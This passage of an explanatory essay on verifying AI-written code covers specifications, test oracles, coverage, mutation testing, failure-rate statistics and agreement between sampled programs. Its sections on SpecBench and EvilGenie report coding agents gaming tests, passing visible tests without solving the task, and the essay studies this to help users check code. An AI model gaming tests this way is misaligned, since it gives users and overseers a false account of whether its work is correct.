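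Users would have to answer few questions. According to *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, the first proposed test matched the intended behaviour in 61% of the MBPP exercises and 73% of those in HumanEval. Finding a test that the simulated user approved took an average of 1.7 questions for MBPP and 1.5 for HumanEval.

### How to judge a specification

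A model can also write the general specification, but someone then has to check the specification too. A good specification accepts behaviour known to be right and rejects behaviour known to be wrong. Lahiri calls the first property soundness and the second completeness. Barr and colleagues swap the two terms in their survey of oracles.

Sorting shows why both properties are necessary. For the input [3, 1, 1, 2], the correct output is [1, 1, 2, 3]. The table shows the results of testing four specifications on this output and on four wrong ones: the empty list [], the unsorted [3, 1, 1, 2], [1, 2, 3] and [1, 2, 3, 3].

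| Specification | Accepts the right output | Wrong outputs it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| In order, and as long as the input | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| A rearrangement in which each number is larger than the one before | No | 4 of 4 |

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. This mistake is easy to make. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay in favour of testing general properties, offers a sorting test that checks only the order, so the empty-list program would pass it on thousands of random lists. Also requiring the right length still allows [1, 2, 3, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 2, 1], although a 1 has been replaced by a 3. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input rules this out,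 because every number must then appear as often in the output as in the input. A specification can also be too strict. Requiring each number to be larger than the one before it rejects the right answer whenever the input contains a repeated number.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, a system that tests a specification by taking an input with its intended output and automatically searching for any other output the specification also accepts. This test works only if each input has a single right output. When sorting people by age, for example, two 30-year-olds can come in either order unless the user cares which is first.

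Another way to test a specification is to count how many wrong outputs it rejects. In *SpecRL* (2026), a model generates plausible wrong outputs, such as numbers that are off by one, and the specification's score is the share it rejects. Endres and colleagues instead ran whole incorrect programs, with a median of 55 different ones per exercise. GPT-3.5 wrote some of them while trying to solve the exercise and others when asked for an error. The accidental errors were harder to catch, so a score based only on deliberate errors is likely to be too high.

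Preconditions need the same scrutiny. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A model's precondition ruled out "+", which the function handles correctly. The postcondition covered only lower-case letters and required only that the result be a capital, so turning "a" into "Q" would have satisfied it. Nobody could have told from a single score that the precondition was too strict and the postcondition too loose.

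Misu and colleagues therefore score the two separately, on valid inputs and on inputs that make the function fail. All the specifications they scored had already passed a verifier, though some had no postcondition at all. Only 35.6% both held for most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. The scoring is approximate. Two PhD students judged by hand whether 100 of the specifications were adequate, and their verdict matched the automatic one in 67 cases.

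### How good AI-written postconditions are

Endres and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the descriptions of 164 exercises and asked it for postconditions. In one prompt they asked it to cover the function's whole behaviour, and in another just one aspect of it. The rejection rates in the table are averages for the postconditions that held for the correct program.

| What GPT-4 described | Held for the correct program | Wrong programs rejected | Accidentally wrong programs rejected |
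|---|---|---|---|
| Whole behaviour | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| One aspect | 77% | 52% | 40% |

The modest postconditions were right more often but rejected fewer wrong programs. Many of them checked little more than whether the output was a number or a list. Suppose that 70% of a model's programs are correct and that the postcondition is right. By the updating rule from the first section, a pass raises confidence to about 80% if the postcondition rejects 40% of wrong programs, and to about 92% if it rejects 81%. For 96% of the exercises, at least one of GPT-4's ten attempts at a modest postcondition was right, but a user without the correct program cannot tell which one.

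In another test, on 525 real bugs from Java projects, the postconditions caught 64, or about one in eight. In one case, a function's documentation gave the number of characters each line of text should have, and GPT-4 turned this into a rule that no line may be longer. The program broke the rule because it miscounted the spaces at the start of lines.

This result pools two models and two prompts, and the best single combination caught 47 bugs. A postcondition also counted only if it held for the repaired program, which a developer still looking for the bug does not have. At best, 39% of GPT-4's postconditions passed that test, so a developer who used them all would have had to sort through many false alarms.

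*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested newer models on 420 functions from 121 open-source projects. On a single attempt, 63% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's sets of postconditions held for the correct code, but only 21% also caught every faulty version of the function. GPT-5's figures were 48% and about 26%. With more than 20 faulty versions per function, catching them all is a stricter test than the averages above. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

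In a sample of the gaps, 78% came from requiring too little of the function's return value. When Claude saw only the code, 39% of its attempts passed both tests for functions under 20 lines, compared with 8% for functions of 40 lines or more.

The models received the function's code, its description or both. Code was generally more useful than a description for writing postconditions that caught faults. But a postcondition derived from code alone describes what the code does, including any mistakes. If the code wrongly keeps one copy of each number, the postcondition will require that too, so a user with a new AI-written program needs a specification that comes from the request.

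### Why Lahiri thinks validation is the bottleneck

Lahiri argues that checking specifications is now the main bottleneck for reliable AI-written code. Tools for running tests and checking proofs have matured over decades, and models can write specifications easily, but only the user can say whether a specification matches what they want.

His best example is a GPT-4 specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an automatic check with altered outputs showed that an empty list always satisfies it, just as an empty list satisfies the weak specification for sorting. The fix was to require that the result contain every element that is in both lists and no others.

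Lahiri co-wrote most of the research he surveys, including the papers on TiCoder and on postconditions. Zhang and Zhai's independent results suggest that writing good specifications is further from solved than he implies, since more than half of GPT-5's first attempts failed even on the correct code. These results don't undermine his main point, which is that a user can ask for many specifications but needs a way to recognise the good ones.

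The automatic measures only partly provide this, because they need examples of correct behaviour. These can come from the current program if the software already exists, but for new software the user has to provide them. The tests that a user approves in TiCoder could serve as these examples, since any general specification that contradicts one of them must be wrong.

### Whether a full specification is worth writing

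*The Specification Spectrum* objects that a full formal specification of a messy real-world application is often much longer and harder to write than the application itself. In such cases, requiring one would only move the guesswork from the code to the specification.

Whether a specification is shorter than the code depends on the task. Sorting can be specified in one short phrase, "in order, and a rearrangement of the input", while a fast sorting program takes many lines. For removing duplicates, the body of the model's program is one line, while Lahiri's postcondition is two lines and still incomplete. Payroll software is a worse case because it consists largely of particular rules about overtime, tax and leave, and a full specification would have to state all of them.

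Lahiri replies that specifications need not be complete to be useful. He recommends starting with a few tests on which different programs would give different results, then adding more where reliability matters most. For payroll, a one-line rule that the payments must add up to the amount leaving the company's account would catch many mistakes without covering tax. The TiCoder study supports this view for small tasks, where answering two questions made a large difference. Nobody has shown a similar gain for a whole application.

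A partial specification supports confidence only in the behaviour it covers. The insecure profile service in Bappy and colleagues' study would have passed a test that users can edit their own profiles. Exposing the flaw would have required a test that they cannot edit anyone else's. A model can generate that test, and even a user who cannot read code could decide whether the service should pass it.

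## What a passed test is worth

Once a user knows what a program should do, the simplest way to check it is to run it. A test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the oracle's answer. How much a pass should raise confidence depends on how well the inputs cover the program's real use, how reliable the oracle is, and whether the program's author was working towards that particular test.

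Suppose an online shop charges €5 for delivery, but delivers orders of €50 or more for free. A model writes this Python function:

```
def delivery_fee(total):
    fee = 5
    if total > 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

The condition should be `total >= 50`, meaning "at least 50". As written, the function gives the wrong fee for exactly one amount, €50.00.

### How testers choose inputs and judge outputs

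| Method | Source of the inputs | What decides whether the output is right | When it catches the €50 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example tests | Someone picks them | An expected output written next to each input | If someone picks €50.00 |
| Property-based testing | A generator draws them at random | A rule that must hold for every input | If the generator draws €50.00 and the rule fixes the fee |
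| Fuzzing | A tool generates them in huge numbers | Usually just whether the program crashes or hangs | Never, because a wrong fee does not crash anything |
| Comparison with an existing program | Anywhere, including records of real orders | The older program's output | If the records include €50.00 and the older program is right |

A good tester picks €50.00 because programmers often confuse "more than" with "at least". Example tests depend on the tester anticipating such mistakes, and no tester anticipates all of them.

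In property-based testing, a tool draws hundreds of inputs and checks the same rule on each. If one breaks the rule, the tool looks for a simpler input that also breaks it, which makes the fault easier to find. The faulty function also satisfies the rule "a larger order never has a higher fee", so that rule cannot expose the fault. The rule "orders of at least €50 have no fee" would expose it, but a generator that draws amounts evenly from €0.00 to €999.99 produces €50.00 only once in 100,000 draws on average. Many tools add values that often cause trouble, such as zero, but these are unlikely to include a threshold specific to this shop.

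A fuzzer often starts from a few inputs and alters them, keeping any that reach a new part of the code. It needs no expected outputs, so it can run for days unattended. *SAFuzz* (Yang, Inani and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed model-written solutions to algorithm exercises with four oracles, which flag a program that runs too long, crashes, gives different outputs for the same input, or shows signs that a number has grown too large for its type. None of the four checks whether an ordinary-looking answer is right. But fuzzing finds faults that ordinary tests tend to miss, and combining the two raised the share of faulty programs caught from 67.3% to 79.5%. Users might see a smaller gain, because half of the prompts steered the model towards a fault, often of the kind a fuzzer looks for, such as slow code.

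An existing program can supply an answer for any input, so testers can replay thousands of real orders through the old and new versions and look for differences. But this method counts the old program's mistakes as correct and reports every deliberate improvement as a failure, so a person then has to sort the improvements from the faults.

### How thorough a suite is

Developers often judge a collection of tests, called a suite, by how much of the program it runs. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes. A test with an order of €80 executes every statement in the delivery function, so it gives full statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a test in which the condition is false, such as an order of €20. The faulty function passes both tests, so a suite can have full coverage on both measures and still miss the fault.

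Mutation testing evaluates a test suite by planting faults in the program. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on all of them. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on it than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants the suite kills, excluding those that behave exactly like the original. If the tool changes `>` to `>=` in the delivery function, the tests with €20 and €80 do not kill the mutant, which shows the tester that no test uses €50.

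Suppose the tester adds that test but copies the expected output, a €5 fee, from the program. The suite now kills the mutant and its score goes up, even though the mutant was the correct version and the new test would fail if someone fixed the fault. A mutation score measures how well a suite detects changes to a program, but not whether the original program was correct.

This happens on a large scale when models write both the code and the tests. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five models write 233,300 Python programs and found 73,785 that behaved differently from a reference solution. Most of these faults were easy to find. From those that fewer than a quarter of the available tests exposed, the researchers kept only the hardest one for each model and task, 6,066 in total. For each fault, they built small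 suites by adding tests from a model-written pool until the suite matched the whole pool on statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score.

Hamidi and colleagues distinguished between triggering a fault, which means running an input that produces a wrong result, and detecting it, which means that a test fails. The test suites triggered 33% of the faults when chosen for statement coverage, 39% for branch coverage and 32% for mutation score, but detected only 1% to 2%. The inputs were often good enough to trigger a fault, but the expected outputs were wrong. They cite evidence that models tend to copy expected outputs from the faulty program.

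The detection rate would be much higher for ordinary faults, since these were the hardest ones. Half of the prompts were also deliberately ambiguous or incomplete, so some of the "faults" may be reasonable readings of a bad request. Even so, the study gives users good reason to ignore a report that a model's own tests cover 100% of its code, unless someone has checked the tests' expected outputs.

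### How many passes support how low a failure rate

If the tests are random draws from real use, their number has a precise meaning. Let p be the chance that the program fails on one randomly drawn use. It then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely, and the upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

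(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 passes and no failures, a user can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most 0.1% of uses. For 99% confidence, the rule uses 4.6 instead of 3. The table uses the exact equation, which gives noticeably different results only when n is small.

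| Passes without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence | Upper limit, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 100 | 3% | 4.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million |

"95% confidence" means that a program with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass all 3,000 such tests less than 5% of the time. The probability that this program's failure rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the user believed before testing. A user who initially considers every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely gets almost the same limit.

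A failure rate of 0.1% can still be too high. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 orders a day would charge up to ten customers the wrong fee daily. The rule also counts all failures equally, whether the program misspells a name or pays a salary twice.

The rule depends on several assumptions, and the most important is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers order exactly €50.00 because they add items until delivery is free. If a tester draws 3,000 amounts uniformly at random between €0.00 and €999.99, there is a 97% chance that none of them is €50.00. The function passes every test, and the rule gives a failure rate of 0.1% or less, but 2% of real orders fail. Drawing 150 orders at random from the shop's records would have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

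The draws must also be independent. Three thousand orders from one afternoon's sale may be so alike that they count as far fewer tests. The oracle must be right on every test. The program and the way people use it must stay the same, so if a developer repairs a failure and reruns the same tests, the passes do not count towards n for the repaired version, which needs fresh draws. The rule also does not protect against attackers, because they look for the inputs that fail.

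Hand-picked tests break the first assumption. The OCaml factorial program passes 20 tests out of 20 if someone picks the numbers from 1 to 20, but it fails on 21. Conversely, one well-chosen test at €50.00 is more useful than tests at thousands of evenly drawn amounts. A hand-picked suite can therefore deserve more confidence than the rule of three gives it, or much less, and no formula converts its number of tests into a failure rate.

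### Suites that accept wrong programs

The best available evidence on hand-picked test suites is how often they have let wrong programs through. AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site, accepts a program if it passes a set of hidden tests, and researchers often treat acceptance as the definition of correct. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) examined 20,375 accepted C++ programs for 106 AtCoder problems using a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files on its own. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, was given only the problem statement and one accepted solution, and then wrote new tests. These tests showed that 589 of the accepted programs (2.9%) were wrong. Adding tests from four other agents raised the total to 906 (4.4%).

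When an accepted program fails a new test, the test may be wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore took the expected output from eight accepted solutions to the same problem, and used a separate program to check that the problem statement allowed the input. They then compared the expected outputs with those of up to 80 accepted programs per problem. Of the 729 programs that had failed consistently, they cleared 125 because the majority agreed with the failing program. Almost all of these cases came from a single problem, on which the answer from the eight solutions was the outlier. Another 15 programs had failed because of rounding differences, which left 589.

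At least 2.9% of the accepted programs in this sample were wrong, so confidence after a pass should have been at most about 97%. The true share may be higher, because a program that passed the new tests may still be wrong. The sample includes only the first 200 accepted programs for each problem, and Xie and colleagues do not extend the figure to the whole site.

AtCoder's own tests were good by most standards. Among programs that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 1,136 that Codex's tests missed. They caught 94% of these known faulty programs overall, while the same number of random inputs as the agent's caught about 83%.

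People wrote the AtCoder programs, but Xie and colleagues also tested programs that models wrote for 41 newer problems from Codeforces, another contest site. Of the 596 model-written programs that passed the public sample tests, at least 63, or 11%, contained a logic error. Contest organisers intend sample tests mainly to illustrate the problem. A user who checks a model's program only on the few examples in the request is relying on much the same kind of test.

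The tests in a working software project mostly check that existing features still work, unlike contest tests, which are meant to catch wrong programs. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), Chong, Ahmed and colleagues asked three models to redo 212 small changes, mostly bug fixes, from eight open-source C projects. They ran each project's own tests where they could, and two PhD students inspected all the patches by hand. The table gives the results for GPT-4o in the seven projects that had tests.

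| Project | Patches that passed the tests | Patches judged correct on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg | 56 | 10 |
| wolfSSL | 17 | 3 |
| Collections-C | 16 | 12 |
| jansson | 15 | 12 |
| libhl | 13 | 11 |
| Bison | 5 | 10 |
| packcc | 2 | 2 |

The last column includes patches that did not pass or that had no tests to run. In each project, the number of patches that both passed and were correct is at most the smaller of the two figures. The smaller figures add up to 55, so at least 69 of the 124 patches that passed were wrong.

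The researchers ran the tests of FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing audio and video, on 56 GPT-4o patches. All 56 passed, but at least 46 were wrong. Since wrong patches passed as often as correct ones, the likelihood ratio was 1, and a pass was no evidence that a patch had fixed the bug. It was still some evidence that the patch had not broken anything else.

Developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The buggy program then passes the test suite, and so does a patch that changes nothing. GPT-4o returned an unchanged function for 15 of the 212 tasks.

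GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers gave it one attempt at each task without letting it run the code. A current coding agent would get many more of these patches right. That would raise the prior odds that a patch is correct, but FFmpeg's tests would be no better at separating correct patches from wrong ones. A user who asks for a bug fix can get much better evidence from a single new test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

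### Tests that reject correct programs

Overly strict tests are well documented in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source projects, and a model solves a task if its changes pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers switch to a successor, SWE-bench Pro. According to Useful Machines, a site that summarised the findings, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. It found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, including some tests that rejected working programs. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the tasks on which flaws were most likely to show up, but those 82 tasks alone are 16% of the 500.

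The successor, SWE-bench Pro, was no more reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of its 731 public tasks and retracted the earlier recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

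Some of the tests required details that the request never mentioned. For example, if a request asks for a way to export a report but the test calls a function named `export_csv`, a working function with any other name fails. OpenAI explains that developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. Other tests let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

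The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may have been too weak, or the model may have guessed the unstated details or remembered them from training. A benchmark score is evidence about the model that writes the code, and users who base their prior odds on it can set them too high or too low because of errors in the score.

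For someone checking a single program, a false rejection usually requires little more than generating another sample. It is more serious when an agent treats the test as correct and changes a good program until it passes.

### When the coding system works towards the tests

A coding agent usually sees the tests and keeps working until they pass. Even simple retrying can make a pass less informative. Of the two models from the section on predictability, model A fails on the same 20 of 100 tasks every time and always solves the rest, while model B has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 20% of the wrong ones. With one attempt per task, 95% of the programs that pass are correct for either model.

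If each model may try up to ten times and keeps the first program that passes, the figure stays at 95% for model B but falls to 82% for model A. Model A now gets up to ten chances at each of the 20 tasks it cannot do, and a wrong program eventually passes on about 18 of them, compared with four when it gets one attempt. A user who sees only the final pass should therefore want to know how many attempts came before it, especially if the model may not be able to do the task at all.

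An agent that reads the test results changes the code wherever a test fails, rather than just retrying, but it isn't under the same pressure to fix anything the tests leave out. The share of wrong programs that pass then rises far above 20%, and if it reaches 100%, a pass is no longer evidence of correctness. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

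Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. When the agent has finished, the researchers run held-out tests, which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can select rows, join two tables and group the results, and a held-out test asks for all three at once. The specification already requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is a simple difference:

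gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the held-out tests. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points between the two. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its parts worked separately but did not share the information they needed to work together.

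The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The gap that only a tenth of runs exceeded was about 27 points larger for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One reason for the increase is that combinations multiply faster than features. Twenty features can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Some of the increase may also come from thinner testing rather than size itself, because the visible suites did not grow with the programs. The short tasks averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, and the long ones 54 for 45,600 lines.

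More capable models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Letting the agents work longer did not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. Better visible tests seem to help mainly when the agent can build the right thing and lacks only feedback.

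Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. They found that deliberate cheating was rare. An unfinished program will also do worse on harder tests, even if it contains no cheating. Either way, a user could be told that all tests passed when the program fails most realistic uses.

Held-out tests add evidence only to the extent that they differ from the visible ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems and held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. In three cases, Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4 model wrote a program that passed both the visible and the held-out tests but did not solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to poorly chosen tests in the original collection. A random part of a suite misses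 the same kinds of errors as the rest of it, whereas SpecBench's held-out tests are of a different kind from its visible ones. Ten tests are also very few. Even if they were drawn at random from real use, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26%.

A few honest attempts also passed all the visible tests but failed a single held-out test, because the program was too slow or missed a rare case. Such a program is still wrong, but failing the test is not evidence of cheating.

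Gabor and colleagues also found that faulty tests encourage agents to game them. On nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or used inputs that the problem did not allow. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 gamed the tests on four of these nine, but on only one of the other 145. If no honest solution can pass, an agent can pass only by gaming the tests.

Users can withhold some of their own tests from an agent and run them only after it has finished. Preferably, these tests combine features in the way the users plan to use them. Once the agent has seen a withheld test fail and repaired the program, that test is no longer hidden, and the next check needs new tests.

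### What Bun's test suite could and could not show

The rewrite of Bun is one of the largest cases in which developers relied on tests to accept AI-written code. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Anthropic's Claude, mainly a pre-release version of Fable 5, translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Most of the work took place over 11 days in May 2026, and the change added over a million lines. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source.

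Nobody could review a million lines in that time, so Sumner relied on reviews by other instances of Claude and on a test suite with a million assertions, each a single check of a result. The suite was unusually well suited to the job. It is written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so it could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig version. The specification was also clear, because the new Bun had to behave like the old one. According to devtake, the suite passed on Linux, macOS and Windows when the team merged the port in May.

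The test results were strong evidence that the port kept the behaviour the tests cover. If Claude had left out a feature or misread a file format, many tests would probably have failed. The suite was also older than the port, so its expected outputs did not come from the Rust code.

On the other hand, Claude could see the tests and worked until they passed, as the agents in SpecBench did. It had the advantage of translating a complete working program file by file, while they had to invent a design that held together. The rule of three does not apply to the million assertions, because developers chose them and many probably check different details of the same run. We therefore can't use them to conclude that Bun's failure rate is below three in a million.

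The clearest examples of what the suite could miss come from the old version of Bun. Sumner lists 13 bugs that the team fixed in the last Zig release, mostly memory-handling mistakes. One caused a crash only if a program reset a data-compression stream while Bun was still writing to it in the background. Another leaked about 6.5 kilobytes of memory each time a program called a function for secure connections. A test that calls the function once and checks the result would pass despite the leak. Bugs like these kept getting into Bun even though the team ran the suite on every change with a tool that detects memory errors, had many tests for memory leaks, and fuzzed the program around the clock.

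Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. That protection covers only what Rust calls safe code, and the port also contained unsafe code, which he planned to reduce later. A Claude instance reviewing the port found one place where the new code compiled without errors but would have released the same memory twice.

A translation can also introduce new mistakes. Developers tend to add tests where a program has gone wrong before, but the translated version may go wrong elsewhere. Hamidi and colleagues concluded from their study that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. If that holds for translation, a test suite written in response to human mistakes will catch fewer of the model's.

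Real use provides evidence separate from tests. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Such use is closer to the random draws that the rule of three requires than any test suite could be. But Claude Code is one program that exercises only part of Bun, and users are much more likely to notice a crash than a slightly wrong result.

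Most people who ask a model for a program have much less to check it against than Sumner did. Their program is new, so they have no older version to compare it with, no test suite that predates it, and no record of real use to draw tests from.

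## Agreement between samples and the model's own confidence

A user who has no older version of a program to compare it with can ask the model for more versions. For example, she could request the online shop's delivery function ten times and run all ten programs on orders of €20, €50 and €80.

| Number of programs | Fee for €20 | Fee for €50 | Fee for €80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | €5 | €0 | €0 |
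| 2 | €5 | €5 | €0 |
| 1 | €5 | €5 | €5 |

An order of €50 has only one right fee, so if one program charges €0 and another charges €5, she can tell without an oracle that at least one of them is wrong.

### What disagreement proves

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a measure called incoherence, the probability that two randomly drawn programs behave differently. In the example, we draw one of the ten programs, put it back and draw again. Both draws come from the group of seven with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, from the group of two with probability 0.04, and from the group of one with probability 0.01. The two programs therefore behave the same with probability 0.54 and differently with probability 0.46.

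When two programs differ on an input, at least one of them is wrong there. The probability that at least one is wrong cannot exceed the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong, and each of these equals the model's error rate on the task. Therefore

disagreement rate ≤ 2 × error rate

A disagreement rate of 0.46 means that at least 23% of the programs are wrong. The actual figure is 30%, because the group of seven is right. If the group of two were right instead, 80% of the programs would be wrong, but the minimum calculated from the disagreement rate would still be 23%. A user who can see the groups can get a slightly better minimum more simply. At most one group is right, and the largest contains 70% of the programs, so at least 30% are wrong.

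Valentin and colleagues mostly count errors per use instead of per program. They draw two programs and one input, and record how often the two outputs differ. For the three orders in the table, the disagreement rates are 0, 0.42 and 0.18, which average 0.20. On average, a random program therefore charges the wrong fee for at least 10% of these orders, and the true figure is 13%.

According to the paper, incoherence never gives a false alarm. This is true in the sense that a model's programs for a task never disagree if all of them are correct. But a disagreement shows only that some of the programs are wrong, and the user's program may be correct. The claim fails even in this sense when a task allows several correct outputs, such as sorting people by age when two of them are 30.

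The disagreement rate also bounds the error rate only from below, so a low disagreement rate puts no upper limit on the error rate. Suppose a user makes 300 comparisons, each with two fresh programs and a fresh input, and finds no difference. By the rule of three, she can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 1%. Valentin and colleagues describe a test of this kind as a way to certify that the model writes correct programs for the task, but it shows only that the programs usually agree.

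### How many errors agreement exposes

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per exercise, and a fuzzer supplied 1,000 inputs for comparing them. The programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP exercises where a model made any errors, and on 66% of those in HumanEval. When the programs showed no differences, 19% of outputs were still wrong on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all exercises. Agreement is therefore evidence that code is correct, but does not guarantee it.

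More programs expose more errors, with diminishing returns. The table shows the share of error-prone exercises that disagreement exposed for GPT-4o.

| Programs per exercise | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Using 50 programs instead of 10 raised the cost of the MBPP run from about $9 to $44. Extra inputs are almost free but helped less. Using 100 times as many raised the MBPP figure only from 68% to 74%.

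A user usually wants one program, and agreement can also help her choose it. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) describes a system that draws many programs and asks a model for test inputs without expected outputs. The system runs every program on every input and groups the programs whose outputs all match. The largest group's share is the confidence score, which is 0.7 for the delivery function. If the share reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns a program from that group. Otherwise it abstains, returning no program. The method relies on correct programs behaving alike, however they are written, while random mistakes tend to differ.

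Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, with 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Without the filter, about 35% of programs were correct. With a threshold that kept wrong programs to 2% of those returned, the system solved 37% of the problems and abstained on nearly all the others. With a stricter threshold, it solved 16% and made no errors.

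These figures make the method look better than it is. They exclude seven of the 219 problems because those have more than one correct output. With them included, 31% of the problems were solved at the same 2% limit. Ravuri and Amarasinghe also chose the thresholds using the same problems on which they reported results. The error-free result rests on only about 33 returned programs, so by the rule of three, the true error rate could be as high as 9%. In a separate test of single models, they set the threshold so that each model kept its usual number of correct answers, and about one in eight of the programs returned for GPT-4.1 was wrong.

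The largest group's share ignores how the other programs are spread. Groups of 7, 2 and 1 have the same largest share as groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1, although the second set is more scattered. Semantic entropy takes this into account. If the groups have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is 0 if all the programs behave alike, 0.80 if they split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, and 0.94 if they split into groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1.

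Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, adapted the measure from earlier work on ordinary text. They group programs by symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values on which two programs differ. If the search finds none within ten seconds, they count the programs as equivalent. They set an uncertainty limit above which the system abstains. With GPT-3.5, the decision to accept or abstain was right for 81% of problems, compared with 37% when they based it on the model's token probabilities. Giving all samples equal weight worked almost as well, at 78%, so the method can also be used with models whose providers hide the probabilities.

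The models are long out of date, and the paper contains two errors. The printed formula adds up −log p without multiplying each term by p, so it is not quite entropy. In one example, a single wrong program holds 99.95% of the probability and two others hold the rest. The formula gives 7.4, which Sharma and David read as great uncertainty, but the actual entropy is almost zero. They also report that the system wrongly accepted a program in only 0.01% of cases, which is impossible with 831 problems because one problem is 0.12% of the total. Their percentages add up to about 100 only if the figure is 1%.

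### When all samples make the same mistake

If ten programs all make the same mistake, the largest group's share is 1 and the disagreement rate is 0, just as they are for ten correct programs. For the earlier request to remove duplicates, for example, all ten may return [1, 2, 3] when the user wants [1, 3].

Ravuri and Amarasinghe found this failure in their own results. On HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the threshold, all because the model had misread the description. After the researchers added one clarifying sentence to each description, the model solved all four exercises with high agreement.

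The researchers conclude that the errors that survive clustering are all misunderstandings of the request, but their LiveCodeBench results do not entirely fit that conclusion. On 14 problems, the largest group of programs did not account for a stated constraint. On another 17, it used an unsuitable algorithm, such as choosing the best next step each time when the problem required comparing whole plans. The researchers had to exclude both kinds of error before an error-free threshold could return as many correct programs as the models normally write. A clearer request might fix the first kind, but not necessarily the second.

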